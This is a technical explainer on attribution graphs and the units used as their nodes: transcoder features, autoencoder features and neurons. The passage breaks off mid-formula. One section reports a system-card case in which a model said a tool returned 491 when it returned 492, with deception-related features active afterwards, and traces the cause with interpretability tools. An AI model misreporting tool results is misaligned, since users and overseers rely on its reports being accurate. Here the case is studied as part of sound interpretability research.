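# Sparse features as the nodes of attribution graphs: how the units are identified and when a traced path can be trusted

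## What an attribution graph is and what its nodes are

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model took to produce one output from one prompt. Most of its nodes are *features*, units that a second neural network learns when it is trained to imitate parts of the model. Its edges show how much each unit raised or lowered another's value. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe in human terms what happens inside a trained network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the method its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

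Attribution graphs are needed because nobody has a list of the mechanisms inside a language model. Engineers write the training procedure, but training produces the mechanisms. Researchers can inspect every number inside the model, but they can learn very little about how it works from the numbers alone.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as *tokens* (words, fragments of words and special characters) and turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*. The embedding is the starting point of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a late layer can read information that a very early layer added.

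Attention layers and *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons) do the adding. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then carries content from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. Attribution graphs cover only the carrying of content, not the computing of the weights. An MLP works on one position at a time and passes the vector there through a layer of neurons.

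After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into *logits*, one score for each candidate next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

### Why the nodes are features and not neurons

Neurons can serve as the nodes of such a diagram in vision models, where researchers have built circuits out of them and some appear to stand for recognisable visual concepts. In language models, a reader would learn almost nothing from a node that represented a single neuron, because neurons there are typically *polysemantic*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that this means a single neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions.

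The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons often have non-zero values, which makes it hard to tell when one is actively firing.

Sparse features are an attempt to undo the spreading. A second network takes a vector from inside the model and rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, often at least 32 times as long, and is trained to keep nearly all of them at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the full set is a *dictionary*. Because the list is long and only a few entries can be active at once, each entry tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a tendency to produce a certain token next. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues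 trained for their small research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token.

Features tend to make sense to people, but training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity rather than interpretability. Researchers work out what a feature stands for after training, from the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

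### Describing activations and imitating a computation

Two kinds of sparse network produce sparse features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes the activations at one point in the model and reconstructs them from a few active features, which describe what is present at that point. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it has to imitate the MLP's computation.

An SAE just before an MLP might show a feature for the word "digital", and another just after it might show a feature for words beginning with D. Both descriptions may be right, but they don't explain how the MLP got from one feature to the other. To connect them, a researcher would have to trace through the MLP's neurons, whose response to any one feature depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder replaces those neurons with features that each detect something in the MLP's input and make a fixed kind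 of contribution to its output, so a researcher can calculate the effect of one feature on another directly. But the transcoder only imitates the MLP, and it can produce the right output through a different computation.

Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with this transcoder gives a *replacement model*. With their largest dictionary, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the small research model's on only half of the test prompts, which is not accurate enough for studying any particular answer. So for each prompt they build a *local replacement model*. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling step) at the values the original model computed on that prompt, and add back whatever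 the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the outputs match the original's exactly. An attribution graph describes this local replacement model.

### One graph in full: how "DAG" comes out

In its worked example, *Circuit Tracing* prompts Anthropic's 18-layer research model with the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model continues with "DAG", which completes the acronym NDAG.

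The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats "DAG" as a single token. (Strictly, the token is "dag", because a special token earlier in the text switches on capitals.) The model therefore has to predict all three letters at once, rather than one at a time.

The graph for this prediction has four kinds of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
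| Token embedding | One token of the prompt, as it enters the model | No | Yes |
| Active feature | One transcoder feature that is active at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error node | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct | No | Yes |
| Output logit | The score of a candidate next token, here "DAG" | Yes | No |

Error nodes add back the part of the original model's activity that the replacement fails to reproduce, which keeps the two from diverging. As a result, some of the activity in the graph comes from nodes that have no interpretation and no traceable cause.

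Three paths run from the prompt to the answer, each starting at a different word. Several features for the word "Digital" are active on its token, and they promote features at the end of the prompt that push the model to produce a D as the first missing letter. In the same way, "Analytics" features promote features for an A in second place, and "Group" features promote features for a G in third. The word and letter features are at different token positions, so attention heads have to carry the information between them. The MLPs at the final position then amplify it.

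The letter features feed into features that Ameisen and colleagues label "say DAG", which raise the logit of the token "DAG". Some letters are partially combined first. For instance, much of the contribution of "Analytics" runs through features for A alone, then "say DA_" features, then "say DAG" features, all in layer 13 or later. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit.

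Besides identifying the letters, the model has to produce an acronym and account for the N that is already written. The graph contains features for being inside an acronym and for being inside one that starts with N, and both have positive edges to the logit.

Unlike the others, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which positions the attention heads attend to. The graph cannot confirm this because their method freezes the attention patterns and does not explain them.

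An edge from an "Analytics" feature to a feature for A in second place, for example, means that on this prompt, in the local replacement model, a certain amount of the second feature's input came from the first with no other feature in between. A positive edge pushes the target up and a negative one holds it down. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold. (The formula is given later, with the construction of the graph.) An edge includes content that attention heads carried from one position to another, but the graph doesn't show why the heads carried it from that position.

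An edge also describes only a single run. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" in a joint report on replications by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. By this they mean that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Likewise, the DAG graph covers one acronym, and showing that the model has a general procedure for acronyms would require evidence from other prompts.

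The diagram with three paths is much smaller than the graph behind it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm prunes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand into *supernodes* and choose which ones to show. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. They share a box in the diagram because only the initial D matters on this prompt.

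### How the method developed and which models it reaches

Researchers extracted sparse features from models before they used them as nodes in attribution graphs. In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Towards Monosemanticity* in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

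Researchers next connected features into circuits, and Hanna and colleagues describe the early methods. Robert Huben and colleagues (2024) set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the model's performance changed, which required a separate model run for each feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (circulated in 2024, conference version 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate the same effects, which is faster but less accurate. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda (2024) built their circuits from transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues say their own graphs use essentially the same core logic as Dunefsky's; they added cross-layer features, error nodes, a different pruning algorithm and an interactive viewer.

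Anthropic published two papers on the same day in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, largely on the 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, with a dictionary of 30 million features. In its opening example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows one path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through features for Texas and another that bypasses them. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes.

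Outsiders could not repeat any of this on Claude because its weights are not public. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a library for open-weight models and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features. The first demonstrations used two small models, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.2 1B (B stands for billions of parameters). By November 2025 the library, circuit-tracer, had ready-made transcoders for those families and for Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. Users can add another model if they have a transcoder for every MLP in it. Neuronpedia generates graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3 4B in the browser, with no code. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced another kind of graph for Qwen3 1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, based on work by the OpenMOSS group. It has extra nodes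 that represent attention and help explain why attention moves information from one position to another.

All of these open models are small by current standards. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, the evidence comes from the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of that model, reports attribution graphs for a few puzzling transcripts. The features came from *weakly causal crosscoders*, which are related to cross-layer transcoders and also span several layers.

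In one test, a software tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis had turned up features related to deception, so Anthropic's researchers traced the output. The graph showed two competing paths, one from the tool's result and a stronger one from an answer the model had computed while processing the question, before the tool ran. Anthropic concluded that the substitution came from this earlier computation and not from an intention to deceive, though features related to deception became active after the model had given the number. In another case, the model kept answering 48 to a geometry problem while its working gave 24. The researchers traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active on the problem statement, which fitted their view that the model had memorised a wrong answer from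 a faulty training label.

In both cases, the method helped with questions Anthropic had about a frontier model. Neither account describes an intervention, which would change the features in the model itself to see whether the output changes accordingly. The traced paths are therefore plausible explanations that still need testing.

### Three questions to ask of any graph

One reason to doubt the DAG graph is that its units may not mean anything. People chose the label "Say DAG" after looking at examples, and the feature behind it may be narrower or broader than the label, or a mixture.

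Another question is whether the graph covers enough of the computation. Even when every feature is labelled perfectly, most of the computation can still be in error nodes, or in the attention patterns, as may have happened with "National". Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage for their pruned graphs but deliberately not for the simplified diagrams, which often omit necessary parts that the researchers consider boring.

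The original model may not work in the way the graph depicts. Good labels and high coverage do not settle this, because both are properties of the replacement model. The exact match between the two models' outputs does not settle it either, because the added error terms guarantee that match however the replacement computes its output. Evidence has to come from the original model. For example, if suppressing the "Digital" features there weakens the features for an initial D and lowers the probability of "DAG", the result supports the path, because the suppression might have had no such effect.

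## Choosing the units: neurons, autoencoder features or transcoder features

The nodes of the DAG graph are transcoder features, but a researcher could instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder or the model's own neurons, which require no second network. The choice affects how to calculate the edges, how much of the model's activity ends up in error nodes, and how much training is needed before building the first graph.

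### Why autoencoder features are hard to connect

Suppose one SAE feature describes the vector entering an MLP and another describes the vector leaving it. Call their activations $z$ and $z'$. To estimate how much the first contributed to the second, a researcher can multiply $z$ by the gradient of $z'$ with respect to $z$, which is the rate at which $z'$ changes as $z$ changes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, split this product into its factors:

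$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

Here $y$ is the MLP's output. Variation in $z$ across prompts is not a problem, since a feature that is barely active should contribute little. The last factor causes the difficulty because it depends on the MLP's neurons, and therefore on everything else that is active. As a result, the same two features can be strongly connected on one prompt and barely connected on another.

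Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a feature after the MLP. A test on one prompt can establish this connection for that prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fires when the later feature doesn't. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general figure, but it doesn't measure the connection's strength on the original prompt.

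A transcoder gets round this by taking the place of the MLP. In the design that Dunefsky and colleagues used, the feature activations and the output are

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input, and $\mathbf{z}$ lists the activations of all the features. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's *encoder vector*, the pattern it detects in the input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a *decoder vector*, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises

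$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the imitation. The second is the sum of the activations, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much weight that sum gets relative to the error.

The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token position, is now

$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

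where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder vector of $j$. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights alone, so it is the same on every prompt, and only the activation $z_i$ changes. If the features are at different positions, the attention weights on that prompt enter the calculation too.

Because part of the connection is fixed, a researcher can learn something about a feature before running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature fires on surnames, mainly Polish ones.

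Transcoder features do not seem to be worse than SAE features in other respects. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the transcoders also preserved the model's accuracy at least as well for a given number of active features. This may favour transcoders somewhat, since the learning rate was tuned only on them. *DifFRACT* (2026) repeats the accuracy comparison in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], with identical architectures and training set-ups. The transcoders were comparable or modestly better in all six places tested.

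### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues changed both the architecture and the penalty. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features at layer $\ell$ have the activations

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell})$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer and $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the layer's encoder matrix. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold, which training also learns, and sets it to zero otherwise. Weak positive responses therefore vanish, whereas ReLU would keep them.

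The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ draws on the features of that layer and of every earlier one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$. So a feature at layer 3 has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), only the final term of the sum remains, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$, and each feature has a single decoder vector.

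Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

In the first, $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output and $L$ is the number of layers. In the second, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy.

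The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, and $c$ controls how soon it levels off. Once a feature is clearly active, making it more active barely raises the penalty, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The earlier loss sums the activations, so it penalizes a strongly active feature more than a weak one. The formula must include the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to match.

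### How closely the imitation matches the model

The standard measurements for a transcoder are L0 (the average number of features active per token) and the share of the MLP outputs that it fails to reconstruct.

| Transcoder | Total features | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT for the 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
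| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK (Zhuo and colleagues) | about 1.2 million | 360 | 27.07% |
| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU (Zhuo and colleagues) | about 1.2 million | 452 | 32.17% |

The rows cover different models and data, so only the two Qwen rows are directly comparable. Both come from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a way to set the number of active features directly. With a sparsity penalty, nobody can predict the final L0 from $\lambda$, and a large CLT may need several compute-intensive training runs to reach a suitable value. The new method pools the features of all 36 layers, ranks them for each token and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. Compared with JumpReLU, it improved reconstruction and reduced the share of features that were inactive over the last stretch of training from 41.2% to 3.2%. However, the JumpReLU version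 didn't use the tanh penalty above, so the result doesn't directly test Anthropic's recipe.

Zhuo and colleagues also show that the error varies by layer. When they gave each layer 10 features per token, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. The pooled ranking moved features towards those middle layers but lowered their error by less than two percentage points. An average reconstruction score can therefore look acceptable even when the CLT does poorly in the layers a particular trace depends on.

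Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the replacement model will make the same predictions as the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives inputs already altered by earlier errors, so the errors build up. The 50% match for the largest 18-layer CLT would presumably be higher on ordinary text, because they excluded easy prompts by keeping only those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

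### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and with a neuron baseline that set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. CLTs did better than PLTs on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores, and both did much better than the neuron baseline.

On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. On another prompt, the replacement score, which is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with PLTs, although the completeness scores were nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78. Each of these comparisons comes from a single prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the average graph scores more than any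 other change of method.

Paths are shorter in a CLT graph because many layers of a model repeat or amplify the same signal. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 write to all the later layers, so the chain disappears. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read and leaves fewer places where a missing feature could break the trace. It may also hide steps that the original model takes, a risk that a later section examines.

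The advantage may not include more accurate output. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) in an image model, ViT-B/32. Replacing MLPs with either type had very similar effects on the model's performance, and both did badly when they replaced the MLPs at all layers and positions.

CLTs also have far more parameters than PLTs. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features, or roughly nine times as many in an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs still match or outperform PLTs for the same training compute, because they need fewer features. They estimate that training a CLT on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B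 version with 5 million.

An actual run by an academic group falls in the same range. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours. They used 300 million tokens, and the stored activations took up around 4 terabytes after compression. They report that their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explain roughly 70–80% of the variance. A university group can do this for a small model, but the compute needed rises steeply with model size, and every new model needs its own CLT.

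### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons need no extra training, and there is no reconstruction error as long as the trace includes all of them. They also avoid the difficulty with SAE features, because a neuron comes after the MLP's nonlinearity and always writes the same vector to the output. It can therefore serve as a node in much the same way as a transcoder feature. The objection to neurons has been the belief that they are too polysemantic and that too many of them take part in any one answer.

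Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons took the wrong values as neurons. An MLP expands its input into a wide hidden layer, then projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. Previous work had often used the coordinates of this projected output. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations before the projection instead, their circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden activation separately, which encourages training to align meanings with individual activations, while the output coordinates are under no similar pressure.

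Arora and colleagues' main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the highest and set the rest to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They also ran the reverse test, removing only the selected neurons. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost entirely, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated it. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size.

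Part of the improvement came from the method used to rank the neurons. With the usual method, Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. With another method, RelP, they no longer did. RelP replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation that holds on the given prompt, much as an attribution graph freezes attention and normalisation. It then calculates gradients in one backward pass instead of ten. The tests ran on the unmodified model.

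Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An automatic trace found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the CLT study. They then scaled each group's activations up or down. This changed the top prediction as expected for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

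This is good evidence that neurons can form a trace that a person can follow. It is weaker evidence that neurons match CLTs, because the two studies used different models and had no common score. Some neurons also fit their group labels poorly. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

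Their result seems to conflict with the March 2025 finding that neurons performed poorly. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier baseline discarded neurons below a threshold, when the obvious comparison would have kept the gradient-based tracing and replaced the CLT with neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found another reason for the gap. They kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and at first got poor results too. They then trained one linear map to correct the output of those neurons. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the MLP output was still reconstructed considerably worse. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves reconstruction without much affecting the model's predictions.

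### Transcoder features that are copies of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are both affiliated with Anthropic, also asked how different the two kinds of unit really are. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with those of every neuron. These models have *gated* MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore counted each neuron as two units, one per sign. They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if both its vectors had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.)

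Neuron features were a minority of every dictionary, but they fired more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers they accounted for over half of all activations. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

The more serious finding comes from comparing the *Jacobians* of the transcoder and the MLP, which are tables of how much each output number would change if one input number changed slightly. If the transcoder works in the same way as the MLP, their Jacobians should be similar as well as their outputs. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

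The neuron features were also the ones that training found reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the pair with about 32,000 features each, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number with a match rose only to 22,000.

On this evidence, a late-layer node that looks like a concept the transcoder has extracted from many neurons may well be a single neuron. This is partly reassuring for a trace, because the node then corresponds to something that exists in the model. It is less clear that the other nodes do. However, the Jacobian describes only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether larger interventions on those features have the predicted effects. Nearly all of their measurements come from per-layer transcoders.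 They also report a preliminary result from two open CLTs, in which the features that wrote most strongly to other layers were the least like any neuron.

The study also includes cases where transcoders do better. The researchers looked for units specific to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself. The figure for neurons was close to zero. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", the model activated three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Neurons are also harder to interpret over their full range of activations than when they are very active. Graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope, one of the main transcoder families, at the usual level of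 sparsity.

### A test with known units

None of these studies can establish which units are right, because nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model whose true units are known. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at any token position, so its output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors. Most of the neurons have a recognisable meaning, such as planning verbs or loud sounds.

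Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same MLP, with the same dictionary size and the same number of active features. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.01 compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

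This result is striking because the set-up should suit the SAE. Its input is the same output it has to reconstruct, which is a sparse sum of the kind SAEs assume. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can find vectors that add up to the right output but have no role in the computation, while a transcoder has to learn which inputs trigger which outputs. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the number of active features or used other sparsity methods, with three random starts each.

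The test supports transcoders over SAEs, but it cannot show that transcoders are better than neurons, since the true units here are neurons. Korznikov and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same model that bears on this comparison, training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the one with 8,192. For each new neuron, about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what it represented. One neuron in the smaller MLP responded to body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. If large language models compress their concepts in a similar way, a graph of neurons will contain many nodes like this one, with unrelated concepts for a transcoder to separate. The smaller MLP only had to copy one layer of a very small model, so the amount of mixing may be quite different in a large one.

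### Training the model so that its own units are readable

Korznikov and colleagues' model is also an example of a third approach, changing the model itself. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

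The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with all other units held at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

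Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how to close a list, the model estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average and lead to the wrong bracket. The full model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero ones have a recognisable role, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

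The drawback is that these sparse models are not the ones people use. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to reach the abilities of frontier models. They have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other, but the results are preliminary. A sparse model used this way would be another imitation, like a transcoder, and would need the same checks.

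### Which units suit which trace

There is little reason to choose SAE features for a path that crosses an MLP. They do no better than transcoder features on readability or reconstruction, and their connections are harder to calculate. They are still useful for describing what is present at one point in a model.

Transcoders make the most sense where neurons are most polysemantic, including in early layers and on prompts that depend on a specific phrase. They are also convenient for small open models, because ready-made transcoders exist for them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter paths, while a per-layer transcoder (PLT) follows the model's own layer order more closely and is simpler to train. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders whose feature count is less than four times the number of MLP neurons.

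Neurons are a reasonable first choice for a model that has no transcoder, or for a path that runs mostly through late layers. Intervening on a neuron also changes a part of the model itself, without going through a learned dictionary. Weight-sparse models suit a researcher who wants to understand in full detail how a transformer could perform some task and doesn't need the answer to apply to a particular deployed model.

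Researchers can also combine the two main options. After building a transcoder graph, they can compare each important feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the model's neurons, using only the weights. If both vectors closely match the same neuron, they can test that neuron in the model itself. Features without a match need more evidence before anyone relies on them.

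## Building the graph and selecting the nodes that matter

Once a model has transcoders, a researcher can build an attribution graph for a prompt from one run of the original model and several backward calculations. The raw graph is too large to read, so a second procedure estimates how much each node and edge matters to the output and discards most of them. The same estimates are also used to calculate the two standard scores for how much of the computation a graph covers.

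### Building the local replacement model

The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. The researcher then applies the transcoder to the recorded residual stream to find which features are active at each token position and how strongly. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer research model, a 12-token prompt yields about 1,000 feature nodes on average.

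Next, the researcher subtracts the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output at each layer and position, and adds the difference back as a constant vector. Each vector becomes one error node. The research model has MLPs in 17 of its 18 layers, so the same prompt has 204 error nodes.

Two nonlinear operations, the computation of attention patterns and normalisation, still lie between one feature and the next. Attention patterns depend on the residual stream, so a feature can change where a head attends as well as what information it moves. Normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so a feature can also change how strongly later layers respond to everything else in that vector. The researcher freezes the attention patterns and these divisors at their recorded values. The path from one feature's output to another's input then involves only addition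 and multiplication by fixed numbers.

The result is the local replacement model, which behaves identically to the original model only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

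### Calculating an edge

The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

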